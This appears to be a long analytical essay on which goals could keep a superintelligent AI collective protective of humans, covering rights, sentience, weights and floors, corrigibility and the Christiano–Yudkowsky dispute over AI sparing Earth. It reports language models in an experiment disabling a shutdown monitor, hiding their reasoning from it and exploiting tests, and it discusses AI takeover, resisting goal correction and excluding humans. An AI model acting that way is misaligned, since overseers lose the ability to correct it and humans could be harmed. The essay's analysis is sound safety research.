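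A goal of avoiding shared disasters would protect humans only where their needs overlap with the collective's, as Bukatin recognises. If atmospheric oxygen permanently doubled or halved, it would be a catastrophe for humans, but AI systems should be able to cope. To cover such cases, the collective needs a goal that refers to humans in some way.

### Goals that refer to humans

The simplest goal is to protect "humanity" and let the collective decide whom that word covers. This goal certainly covers the people alive when the collective adopts it. Designers could make it more precise by listing those people and adding all their descendants, but they would still have to decide whether an upload of a listed person, or a copy of that upload, counts as a descendant.

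Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes that an AI system should have the final goal of loving humanity. He means the love found among close friends and family, together with compassion for those in need. Psychologists have found that people consider it essential to love to care about someone's well-being for that person's own sake. Prinzing thinks this goal would avoid the absurd results that simpler goals can have. For example, an AI system told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in everyone's brain. A system that loved people wouldn't do this, because it would want them to flourish.

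Prinzing is less certain about whom the system should love. "Humanity" might be too narrow if it excludes animals or extraterrestrial life. But a system that loved animals and fetuses might prevent people from eating meat or having abortions, which could be a wrongful imposition. He leans towards "all persons" and suggests that the system might discover for itself who counts as a person. This would let the definition improve as knowledge grows, but the collective would then decide whom its goal covers.

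Prinzing wants the AI system to love everyone equally, so that it would never harm one person just to satisfy another's hatred. Bukatin quotes Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who hoped that AI systems would feel towards people as parents feel towards their babies. Such love would be less impartial, because parents usually put their own children first. A collective that loved humans this way would protect them even if it met far more numerous beings that deserved equal concern, but those beings might suffer as a result.

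Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take another approach. Their AI system tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want, without guessing what they actually want. A person's power, in one version of their formula, is

W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₙ²)

where each V is the probability that the person would achieve a certain goal if they pursued it. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits (4 × 0.5² = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0). The formula therefore rewards the system for making people's lives more predictable as well as for giving them more options.

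To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^(−W), where W is the person's power in bits, and add up the scores. If someone with 1 bit, a choice between two options, loses that choice, the total falls by 0.5. One other person who already has at least 1 bit can never gain enough to make up for this, but several people's combined gains can. If three people each go from two options to four, the total rises by 0.75. In a population of billions, there would nearly always be enough people whose gains could outweigh the victim's loss.

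Designers could strengthen the protection by raising the parameter that multiplies W in the exponent, which Heitzig and Potham set at 1. If it were 34, the combined gains of ten billion people who already had 1 bit each could not outweigh one person losing their last choice. The system would then focus almost entirely on the people with the least power.

Changes in the system's ontology affect this goal too. Suppose the system counts every separate state of the world as a possible goal. A person who can reach any of the four cells in de Blanc's corridor then has 2 bits of power. When the system learns that the corridor has five cells, the figure rises to about 2.3, even though the person can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states partly to avoid problems like this when the model becomes more detailed. The system also needs to know which beings are human.

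### Goals that refer to a general feature

Bukatin suggests that the collective should take the interests of all sentient beings into account. By "sentient" he means having subjective experience that can go better or worse, probably in several ways that don't reduce to a single number. Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, describes a similar ideal in which a superintelligence would value every sentient being, useful or not. Yamakawa considers this a realistic prospect.

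Conscious humans are the clearest examples of sentient beings, so any theory that excluded them would be hard to believe. Other entities are harder to classify because, as Bukatin admits, we have no good theory of which entities are sentient. He hopes that experiments linking human brains to electronics will show AI systems what human experience is like. But the experiments could also cause an ontological crisis if they led to a better science of the mind that had no place for "subjective experience", just as quantum physics has no place for the atoms of classical physics.

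Pseudokindness is a slight concern that existing weaker agents get some of what they want, whatever the motive behind it. It requires a way to tell what an agent wants, but not a theory of consciousness. Human preferences can be difficult to tell because they change and, as Heitzig and Potham point out, no one can fully identify them from behaviour. A collective could also make people easier to satisfy by persuading them to want less. And because the concern covers only agents that already exist, the only reason it gives the collective to let people have children is that people may want them. Whether a slight concern would be enough to keep humans safe is a separate question.

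Another candidate is a system of individual rights, or of boundaries around each individual that others may not cross without consent. Bukatin, who added this idea to his notes in December 2024, stresses that it assumes a world made up mostly of lasting individuals, which the future may not be. If members merge, split and exchange memories, it is hard to say who holds a right, or whether an agent that makes a thousand copies of itself now holds a thousand rights. Bukatin also cites Joe Carlsmith's essays on liberal norms and boundaries, though Carlsmith doubts that such norms and boundaries would secure a good future on their own.

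Kornai and colleagues base their proposal on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle that agents must respect the rights to freedom and well-being of those they affect, as well as their own. Gewirth argues, roughly, that an agent acting for a purpose thinks that purpose is good. It needs freedom and some well-being to achieve any purpose, so it must claim a right to them. Its only basis for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes. He concludes that it would contradict itself if it denied other agents the same right, since they have the same basis for claiming it.

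If the argument works, a collective would find better reasons to respect humans as it became more rational. Kornai and colleagues call this a safety dividend. They expect rationality to last because more rational agents would outcompete less rational ones, but they think human values may fade. They also doubt that human morality would be much use to beings that can copy and restart themselves, because it developed among people who cannot.

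The most doubtful step in Gewirth's argument is from needing something to having a right to it. An agent could want others not to interfere with it, and even try to stop them, without believing that they owe it anything. It could then treat humans badly without contradicting itself. In 2019, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked a formal version of the argument by computer, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises. The check doesn't show that a superintelligence would accept the premises or act on the conclusion. Kornai and colleagues acknowledge that it might not act on the conclusion, and propose testing which combinations of reasoning and motivation work best in systems that can only prove theorems, though most of this work is still only planned.

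The principle also covers only agents that can act on purposes and reason about them, so it may exclude infants and people with advanced dementia. A superintelligence might consider the reasoning of ordinary adults little better and exclude them too.

| Goal | Whom it covers | Does the meaning survive new knowledge? | Does it surely cover humans? | Who could gain by redefining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
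| Humanity by name | Members of the human species | Poorly, because uploads, hybrids and edited descendants are unclear cases | Yes at first, but perhaps not their descendants | Members that want human resources, or AI systems that claim to be humanity's heirs |
| Love of humanity | Humans, or all persons | It could improve, if the collective investigates honestly | Very probably, apart from disputed cases such as people in comas | The members that decide who is a person |
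| Human power to act | Humans, whatever they want | Partly, but it needs a definition of "human" | Yes, if that definition is right | Whoever chooses which possible goals count |
| All sentient beings | Beings with subjective experience | Uncertain without a theory of sentience | Almost certainly | Members that falsely claim to be sentient, or deny that others are |
| Pseudokindness | Existing weaker agents with preferences | Fairly well, though "want" is vague | Yes, but not future generations | Members that can change what people want |
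| Individual rights | Lasting individuals | Poorly, if minds merge and split | Yes, while they remain distinct individuals | Members that can divide into many rights-holders |
| Gewirth's principle | Agents that act on purposes and can reason | Fairly well | Most adults, but perhaps not infants | Members that set the standard of rationality |

Members could gain by redefining whom the goal covers, either narrowing it to exclude beings whose resources they want or widening it to include themselves. A simple safeguard against narrowing is to give examples along with the general term. The rule could state that everyone alive on a certain date counts as a sentient being, a person or an agent. If translating the rule into a new theory's terms excluded any of them, the collective would have to reject that translation. This would protect those people but leave their descendants' status open, and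 it would not prevent widening.

### Oxygen and outnumbering

Bukatin compares human-centred thinking to the old astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. People care how the night sky looks from Earth, but they can predict it better with a theory that gives the Earth no special place. He hopes that human safety will likewise follow from a goal that gives humans no special place.

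A general rule about sentient beings has to be combined with specific facts, just as modern astronomy can predict the view from Earth only if we add the Earth's position to the general theory. For example, the rule protects oxygen only once we add that some sentient beings breathe it. A superintelligent collective would know this, so missing the fact is unlikely to be a problem. The more serious problem is that the rule must also give the fact enough weight against the interests of everyone else it covers.

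Humans could become a tiny minority of those the goal covers. Software is easy to copy, so a collective might one day include 10¹⁵ digital minds. If ten billion humans lived alongside them and every mind had equal weight, humans would have about 1/100,000 of the total weight. Suppose a project gives each digital mind one unit of welfare and takes 50,000 units from each human. The total gain is 10¹⁵ units and the total loss is 5 × 10¹⁴, so a collective that judged projects only by total welfare would approve it.

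A small share matters less for things that the collective can divide. One part in 100,000 of a very large supply of energy could still be more than humans use now. But everyone on Earth shares one atmosphere. If digital minds would prefer less oxygen, perhaps because it corrodes their machinery, humans can't keep just their small share of the air breathable. They need the whole atmosphere to stay roughly as it is, even though the digital minds have almost all the weight.

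Under a rule that protects sentient beings, digital minds could outnumber the humans it covers only if they are sentient. Heylighen argues that AI systems have no drive to keep themselves alive, because they didn't evolve as organisms that must constantly maintain themselves. On his view, they don't value their own survival and we needn't worry about their suffering. If that's right, and sentience requires such a drive, the rule would give digital minds no weight, and humans would share its protection only with animals. But then the collective's members would gain nothing from the rule. If the members are sentient, they have a reason to support it, but they can also outnumber everyone else it protects.

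Rules that don't add up welfare are less likely to fail humans when digital minds outnumber them. The collective could guarantee every sentient being the conditions it needs to survive, and compare total welfare only among plans that respect this guarantee. It then couldn't remove the oxygen humans need just because digital minds preferred less of it, however many there were. The guarantee would protect humans less clearly only if some digital minds couldn't survive with that oxygen, and those minds could probably move elsewhere more easily than humans could. Individual rights and Gewirth's principle can both work this way.

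The collective could still become unable to honour the guarantee if members created beings faster than it could support them. It would need a rule about who may create new beings and who must provide for them. Alternatively, it could give humans a fixed share as a group, which copying would not reduce. That would bring back a human-centred term and the problem of deciding who belongs to the group.

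So combining general and specific terms seems better than choosing between them. A general term gives the goal a reason that doesn't depend on one species. A guarantee for each individual prevents large numbers from outweighing any one individual, and a list of examples ensures that present-day humans count.

### Goals that accept correction

Any definition people write today will probably contain mistakes, and a goal that never changes would preserve them. But if anyone could change the goal, it might not protect humans for long. Bukatin thinks nobody can state the right invariants once and keep them fixed. The collective would have to discover and refine them together with humans, AI systems and anyone else able to express an opinion. That process would need to be fair and stay fair, since he thinks a rigged one might be as bad as having none.

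One way to allow refinement is to keep the goal fixed and let the collective's beliefs about it improve. In Prinzing's proposal, the goal of loving all persons stays the same while the system learns who is a person. A collective has no reason to resist this learning, since it helps the collective achieve the goal it already has. But if the collective learns the wrong thing, humans can correct it only by persuading it.

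The other way is to let people change the goal itself. Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent this, as Everitt and colleagues found with their realistic agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a corrigible goal as one that gives no such reason. More exactly, an agent with a corrigible goal would choose the same actions even if it knew that updates sent through the approved channels would not change its goal. A corrigible goal is recursively corrigible if every agent it gives a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal.

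Hudson also shows how to build such goals. Suppose a collective wants to build a dam, and humans might send a correction that stops the work. The project is worth 10 if the collective refuses corrections and an average of 6 if it accepts them. The collective could also disconnect the channel for corrections first, which would delay the work and reduce the project's value to 9. If its designers only forbid it to refuse corrections, it will disconnect the channel, because 9 is better than 6.

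In Hudson's method, the agent is free to refuse corrections at no cost. Its reward for each plan is what the plan would have been worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts. With a bonus of 0.1, the three main options come out like this:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after Hudson's change |
|---|---|---|
| Build and refuse corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Build and accept corrections | 6 | 10.1 |
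| Disconnect the channel, then build and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by building the dam and accepting any correction. It gets its reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. To make the goal recursively corrigible, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack such a goal, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. He proves that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have with the penalty alone.

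The proof assumes that we already know which actions would create an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. Hudson leaves a full definition for later work, but suggests that in the short term these actions might include training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. They would be harder to define for a collective. Each member might accept correction even though a new voting rule or trading arrangement made the group resist it. Nobody would have built an agent in the ordinary sense, so the penalty might never apply.

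Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using instructions in their prompts and no extra training. The models had to solve programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When they had a way to disable the monitor, they used it 73 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent when their instructions described the corrigible version of the goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning from the monitor also fell, from 17 per cent to almost none. But the models were no less likely to exploit the tests, which they still did about 92 per cent of the time. A collective with a corrigible goal could likewise harm humans until somebody corrected it.

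Much would then depend on who controlled the approved channels. Hudson warns that those in control could replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves their own interests. He suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to limit who can send updates and what they can change. If humans as a group controlled the channels of a superintelligent collective, it would need a definition of "human" to know whose corrections to accept. An error in that definition could lead it to reject corrections from the people best placed to fix the error.

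The collective could reduce this risk by fixing some parts of the goal and leaving others open. Letting corrections add beings to the protected group but never remove any might not protect humans. If everyone in the group had equal weight, adding enough digital minds would leave humans with almost none of the total weight. It would be safer to fix the minimum that each existing individual receives, and the right of listed people to send corrections, while leaving the definition of "human" open. As listed people died, the collective would have to replace them using a rule that didn't depend on its own definition of "human".

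## How much weight the weaker need

A collective could know exactly which beings are human and still care too little about them to keep them alive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks even slight concern might be enough, because a civilization that can use the energy of whole stars would give up almost nothing by sparing the humans on one planet. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a superintelligence would make even that small sacrifice.

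### The cost of sparing humans

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares explains why an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. It could use the energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, so killing them could be simpler than guarding against a rival.

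Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should talk about quantities. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI system's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. In his view the main drawback of sparing them is delay, because industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the climate. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow expansion by about a month, which is less than a hundred-billionth of a ten-billion-year future. Carl Shulman added that the AI systems could assign several superintelligent police to each human, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what keeps the human alive.

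If protecting weaker agents takes that few resources, a tiny preference for doing so could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or even on respecting gods they don't believe in.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), gives a figure for the sunlight alone. By the time the Sun's light reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance between the two. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. With both lengths in metres, its share of the light is

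πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. A collective that left a gap in its collectors for the Earth would be slightly poorer, so it would close the gap unless it wanted something on the other side.

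In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. The example suggests that rich agents often give away a small share of their wealth, but Arnault chose the causes, so no particular recipient can count on getting any. Another reader objected that the essay left Christiano's argument unanswered. Yudkowsky does describe his target as narrower, the belief that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is large.

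The sunlight figure can overstate the energy needed to keep people alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food and keeping people warm would take much more.

It can also understate how much the collective would give up. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that mass-energy limits how much a computer can calculate. A collective that wanted the Sun's mass would give up nearly all the mass in the solar system by leaving the Sun alone. It could instead take the Sun apart and supply the Earth with artificial light. Or it could wait until it had spread through the galaxy, where the Sun would be only one of at least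 100 billion stars.

The figure is even less informative about a collective that has not yet left the Earth, because the land and electricity humans use would be a large part of everything within its reach. Christiano thinks the danger is greatest when AI systems are fighting one another, since a few days' lead could win one side a much larger share of the total. He also worries about weaker AI systems that kill many people while taking control, and about impatient ones. If a collective values each year 5 per cent less than the year before, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to achieve by about 0.4 per cent, which is about nine million times the sunlight share.

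One commenter compared the Earth to a national park, since its share of the planets' total mass is probably no larger than parks' share of the Earth's land. Another replied that the comparison wouldn't hold if we weighted land by its economic productivity. This objection matters most early on, when the Earth is the collective's most productive place.

People who accept most of this arithmetic still disagree about the outcome, and all of them are judging systems that nobody has observed. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Greenblatt at first gave the same odds that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, but later lowered them to about 20 per cent. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) describes industrial expansion as deadly by default if the AI systems' motivation to keep humans alive is too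 weak to justify the resources required. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks this kind of incidental death is unlikely because humans would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it soon with anything like modern methods.

### Weights and floors

A slight concern for humans need not give them a slight share of the resources. Let R be all the resources a collective has, h the part it leaves to humans, and w the weight it gives them. The weight on its own projects is 1 − w, so the two weights add up to 1. Suppose it maximises

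w × h + (1 − w) × (R − h)

If a collective puts weight w on humans and 1 − w on its own projects, each unit of resources adds w when it goes to humans and 1 − w when it goes to the projects. Humans therefore get nothing if w is below one-half. A collective that put 49 per cent of the weight on humans would treat them exactly as an indifferent one would.

Now suppose it maximises

w log h + (1 − w) log(R − h)

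The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. At the best division, moving a unit either way would gain nothing, so w/h = (1 − w)/(R − h). Solving for h gives h = wR. Humans get a share equal to their weight, so a weight of one thousandth would give them more than two million times the sunlight share. They always get something, because log h falls without limit as h approaches zero.

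A collective might also care only whether humans survive, not how much they have. It would then spare them whenever it valued their survival more than what it would give up by sparing them. Christiano's argument works best for this kind of goal or the logarithmic one. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. An AI system might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but if its industry is dismantling the Earth, the air and food you need will cost more than a dollar.

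The collective could instead follow a rule that h must never fall below a fixed floor, F, which doesn't depend on w.

| The collective's goal | Humans' part if w is a thousandth | Humans' part if w is a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| Add up resources, with weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| Add up logarithms, with weights | A thousandth of everything | A trillionth of everything |
| Own projects, plus w if humans survive | What they need to survive, at the cost of their sunlight | Nothing, if survival costs that much |
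| Own projects, but never let h fall below F | F | F |

For the third goal, w is the value of human survival as a fraction of the value of all the collective's other projects. The fourth goal assumes that the collective has enough resources to meet the floor and gives humans only what the rule requires.

How a collective makes decisions affects which of these goals it resembles. Suppose 1,000 members have equal resources. If one of them cares only about humans and spends everything on them, humans get a thousandth of the total, as with the logarithms. If all 1,000 give humans a weight of a thousandth and add up resources, each prefers its own projects and humans get nothing. The average concern is the same in both cases. So humans do better when a few members care a great deal and control their own budgets, although the collective could then stop caring about humans if it lost a single member.

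Yudkowsky argues that a collective that wanted only a modest amount of sunlight and left the rest alone would not stay that way through self-modification. An agent content with a good enough result could get one by building a successor that always wants more, and nothing in its goal would stop it from doing so. A floor for weaker agents would therefore have to bind the collective's successors too.

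A floor also can't be absolute, because almost any large project carries some risk to humans. The rule has to set a limit on that risk. If it allowed a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of extinction over a million years would be about 63 per cent.

### How a small weight erodes

Suppose the collective values human survival at a thousandth of everything else, and this weight halves at each revision. After 21 revisions, the weight is about 4.8 parts in 10 billion, just above the sunlight share. After 22, it is about 2.4 parts in 10 billion, and the collective takes the sunlight. The humans would notice nothing during the first 21 revisions, because the collective would still be sparing them.

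With the logarithmic goal, humans would get some warning, because their share would halve at every revision, starting with the first. It would fall below the sunlight share at the same point, but until the 39th revision it could still cover the 800 gigawatts that their bodies use.

Starting with a larger weight would help little. If human survival initially counted half as much as everything else, 500 times as much as in the first example, the weight would fall below the sunlight share after 31 revisions instead of 22. Slowing the erosion would help much more. A weight of a thousandth that lost 1 per cent at each revision would stay above that share for more than 1,450 revisions.

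Christiano thinks there is almost no selection pressure against very slight kindness, since it takes so few resources. This is plausible if kindness only means giving up some sunlight. But a collective also has to check that each successor still has the goal. If checking takes a millionth of the collective's resources, it takes about 2,200 times as much as giving up the sunlight. A collective that valued human survival at less than a millionth of everything else would then not find the checking worthwhile. The bets between members that Critch described could also shrink the weight given to human survival, without any redesign.

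Whether a floor would last longer depends on how revisions change it. If each revision has a 1 per cent chance of deleting the rule and otherwise leaves it intact, the rule has an 80 per cent chance of surviving 22 revisions and about an even chance of surviving 69. If each revision instead halves the floor, a floor set at exactly what humans need will be too low after the first. Revisions could also loosen the limit on risk. If the limit started at one in a million and doubled each time, after 20 revisions the rule would allow an action that was certain to kill everyone.

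A floor is better than a weight when protecting humans suddenly requires a much larger sacrifice. Suppose that, during a war among AI systems, sparing humans would mean one side losing 1 per cent of everything it values. A weight of a thousandth would not be enough to save them, but a floor would still forbid killing them. That side would then have a strong reason to abolish the floor, which it had probably never considered doing while the rule meant giving up almost nothing. A floor therefore resists gradual erosion better, provided that revisions copy it exactly, but it is likely to fail suddenly, when humans most need it.

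A missing written rule is also easier to notice than a 50% drop in a weight spread through a large neural network, although a collective can keep a rule's text and stop obeying it. Combining the floor with a weight seems safest. Even a small weight on human survival would ordinarily give the collective a reason to maintain the floor and repair it after a mistake, and the floor would protect humans in an emergency when the weight was too small to do so. The collective should also set the floor well above the minimum, so that a small error in copying it wouldn't be fatal.

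### What a slight concern might be for

Soares accepts that a superintelligence might give humans an enjoyable future with a trillionth of its resources, if it spent that share in precisely the right way on what existing humans want. His main objection is that any slight concern it had would probably be for something else. He argues that making an AI system care even a tiny bit about what existing humans want is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

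He and Christiano argued about this in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 post by Soares. Christiano's evidence is that humans, the one example we have of intelligent minds, care at least slightly about the wishes of creatures too weak to threaten them. He estimates that we would collectively spend much more than a millionth of our resources on such creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers train them to treat people well, so he sees no good reason to be confident that they would care a million times less than we do.

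Soares doubts that humans have this kind of concern. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings that understood friendship, which would serve his own idea of a good life for fish. An AI system that cared about humans in this way might turn them into something it liked better, or grant their wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. It's also unclear whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting it grow up.

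Christiano replied that most people trying to help a creature would try something else if they saw that it hated their help. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its true interests to avoid killing it. This is a good answer if the collective proposes something people would plainly reject, but it is less convincing about gradual change. Soares pointed out that people might approve each step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. Asking for consent at every step would not prevent this unless the collective also told people where the steps were leading.

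The argument led Soares to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI system would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. This brought him closer to Christiano's view about survival, but warping humans would be a poor result for a goal of protecting them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that concern for existing beings would survive long reflection. An agent that examined its values carefully might see no reason to favour the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones it could create. Another commenter answered that agents with any kindness would avoid a process of reflection that led to results they found horrifying. Habryka replied that the process might seem reasonable to the AI system and horrify only us. The risk of losing this concern is greater for a collective that redesigns itself many times, because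 each generation would judge the next step by values that earlier steps had changed.

Another participant asked why an AI system that is one trillionth kind might not also be one trillionth cruel. Christiano agreed that AI systems might have preferences that conflict with ours, and said he was arguing only against the claim that they wouldn't care either way. But the possibility weakens the case for relying on small weights. If the collective divides its resources as the logarithmic goal does, a slight preference for cruelty gets a share, just as a slight preference for kindness does. A guaranteed supply of energy would not protect people from that, so they would also need a rule about what the collective may do to them, such as a ban on altering anyone without informed consent.

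## Self-interested reasons to protect the weak

A collective that didn't care about humans might still adopt a rule of protecting them if its own members benefited. The advantage of such a rule over a slight concern for humans is that the members would have a reason to keep it at every redesign, for as long as it benefited them.

### The insurance argument

Bukatin thinks strong members might protect the weak because they could one day be weak themselves. In *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, he makes this argument about sentient members, in roughly four steps:

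1. The collective includes many members whose experience continues for a long time, and who want to go on existing and having good experiences.
2. If the collective protects only a chosen group, its criteria for that group may change as it develops, so any member might one day find itself outside.
3. Each of these members reduces that risk by supporting a rule that protects all sentient beings.
4. Together they keep enough influence, through every upheaval, to maintain the rule.

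Humans benefit because they are sentient too. The members don't have to like humans, or even think about them.

Bukatin later made a similar argument for individual rights. It concerns individuals that have long-term goals and last for a very long time, perhaps forever. None of them can predict how capable it will be in the distant future, or how much power it will have compared with the others, so each can expect to gain from a world order that strongly protects individual rights. If such individuals together hold enough of the total power, they will be willing and able to maintain that order. This version doesn't mention sentience and needs no test for it, but it helps humans only if they count as individuals with rights.

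People support benefits for the disabled partly from a similar motive, since anyone can become disabled. But nobody expects to become a cow, so this motive gives people no reason to protect cows. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which of these cases is more like the relation between a superintelligent member and a human.

### Illustrative numbers

The figures here are invented, but they show what the argument needs. Let losing protection cost a member 1,000, in whatever units it measures its interests. Extending protection from the members down to humans costs each member 0.5. A member gains from the extension if

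p × 1,000 > 0.5

where p is the amount by which the extension reduces the member's own chance of losing protection.

A member might itself fall to the human level, perhaps after an accident or the loss of its hardware, and so lose protection. If the chance of this is 0.0001, protecting humans is worth only 0.1 to the member. That is a fifth of what the member would give up to protect them, so it would vote against doing so.

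The collective might also later move the line between those it protects and those it doesn't. If drawing any line adds a 0.001 chance that the member will later be on the unprotected side, avoiding that risk is worth another 1.0. Protecting humans is then worth 1.1, more than twice what the member gives up to do it. The member gains only if the added risk is above 0.0004, so the argument depends mainly on whether lines move.

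Whether protecting humans serves a member's own interests also depends on how long that member expects to exist. Suppose the figures above cover 1,000 years, and another member expects to exist for only ten. Its share of the burden is 0.005. Its chance of losing protection is a hundredth of the earlier 0.0011, and it has only a hundredth as much future to lose. Protecting humans is therefore worth 0.00011 to it, about 1/45 of its share of the burden. A collective that replaced its members at every redesign would have little self-interested reason to protect humans, unless its members cared about their successors as much as themselves.

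The most powerful members may also need insurance the least. Suppose a tenth of the members hold 60 per cent of the power and are so secure that a line adds only 0.0001 to their risk. Protecting humans is worth 0.2 to them, so they oppose it. The other nine-tenths gain from it but hold only 40 per cent of the power. Bukatin's fourth step can therefore fail even when most members would benefit from the rule.

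### The veil of ignorance

Bukatin's members choose rules without knowing where they will end up, and the philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented. He argued that they would try to make the worst position in society as good as possible.

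But Rawls's veil hides everything about a person's position, while a member of a collective knows a great deal about its own. Harsanyi had proposed a version in which each chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. If a collective had 10,000 members and lived alongside ten billion humans, a chooser would have a 99.9999 per cent chance of being human. Protecting humans would then be worth almost 1,000 to it, instead of 0.1. Behind the veil, the weak count because they exist, whereas in the insurance argument they count only to the extent that the strong expect to become weak themselves.

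Rawls also assumed that the people choosing principles of justice were roughly equal in power, so that none could dominate the rest, and he left animals out of his theory. Compared with a superintelligence, humans might be more like the animals than like the people choosing.

Finally, a member that learns its position may lose its reason for supporting the rule, whereas Rawls's people can learn their positions without changing which rules were fair. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes between a strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses (ex ante) and one that turns out best (ex post). Fire insurance is often worth buying ex ante, but someone whose house never burns down would have been better off ex post without it. Similarly, a member that became secure at the top of the collective would have been better off ex post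 without the rule, but unlike the homeowner, it might be able to stop supporting the rule once it knew this.

### Whether lines move

The line between protected and unprotected agents is most likely to move if it depends on how agents compare with one another. A rule might protect any mind at least a thousandth as capable as the most capable one. If the leaders' ability doubled at each redesign, a member that started level with them and stayed the same would lose its protection after ten redesigns (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Older versions would routinely fall below the line, so their added risk would be far higher than 0.001.

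But the collective could exclude humans with a fixed threshold instead of a relative one, by protecting every mind more capable than any human who has ever lived, and no others. An undamaged member would never fall below that threshold, however far ahead the most capable members moved.

Bukatin worries that after the collective excludes humans and takes their resources, its strongest members might do the same to its weakest. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of this process in 2008. In a simplified version, the members have nearly equal power, and any group with more than half of the total power can permanently expel the rest. Every member looks ahead and wants above all to avoid expulsion.

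Two members can't share power safely, because the slightly stronger one has more than half of it and expels the other. Three members can, because if two of them expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so it refuses. Groups of four, five or six are unsafe, because three members can hold more than half the power and expel the others, knowing that a group of three will be safe. A group of seven is safe, because expelling anyone would take at least four members, and whether four, five or six remained, some of them would be expelled next.

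Fear of being next can therefore protect members that could not defend themselves alone, but it doesn't protect humans in this model. If the seven members exclude humans who have no power, the balance among the seven stays the same and no member becomes more vulnerable. The members might indefinitely exclude agents that can't resist without going on to exclude any that can.

In reality a member's power can change, so one that is strong now might later be unable to resist. That gives it some reason to want protection for the powerless, but only in proportion to its chance of becoming powerless. The model also leaves out mistakes. If members misjudge one another's power, a group that should be stable may start expelling members anyway, and a member that expected this would have a better reason to support a universal rule.

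A rule that protects everyone might also be easier to agree on than one with any particular cut-off. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) applies this idea, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to morality. It imagines beings from many civilizations who all try to give the same answer to a question such as whether lying is bad. If the members of a collective had to settle on a protective rule in this way, one without exceptions might be the obvious choice.

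A comment on *Schelling Goodness* points out that the answer depends on how the question is framed. A civilization that steals from outsiders might agree that stealing is bad if it could give only one answer. But it would find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from its own group and stealing from others, and it might expect agreement that the first is bad and the second is good. For a collective, a rule that protects only members could be as obvious a choice as one that protects everyone.

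### Members that can verify one another

Bukatin's bargain is like insurance in that it works only if the members who turn out not to need protection still provide it. A member considering the bargain knows that whichever members become the most powerful will be tempted to stop protecting the rest, so it wants a commitment that will still bind them after everyone knows their rank.

The members could provide this by adopting the protective rule as a final goal and letting one another inspect the result, like the agents described by Miller and colleagues. A member that later became the most powerful would still want to keep the rule. The insurance argument could thus produce a final goal instead of a policy that lapses.

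But members that can inspect one another this well can also permanently set a line that excludes humans. They could all adopt the goal of protecting every present member and its successors, then check that no one was able to change it. This would remove the 0.001 risk of being on the wrong side of a moved line, leaving only the 0.1 that protecting humans was originally worth. The inspection could be imperfect, as long as it brought the added risk below 0.0004.

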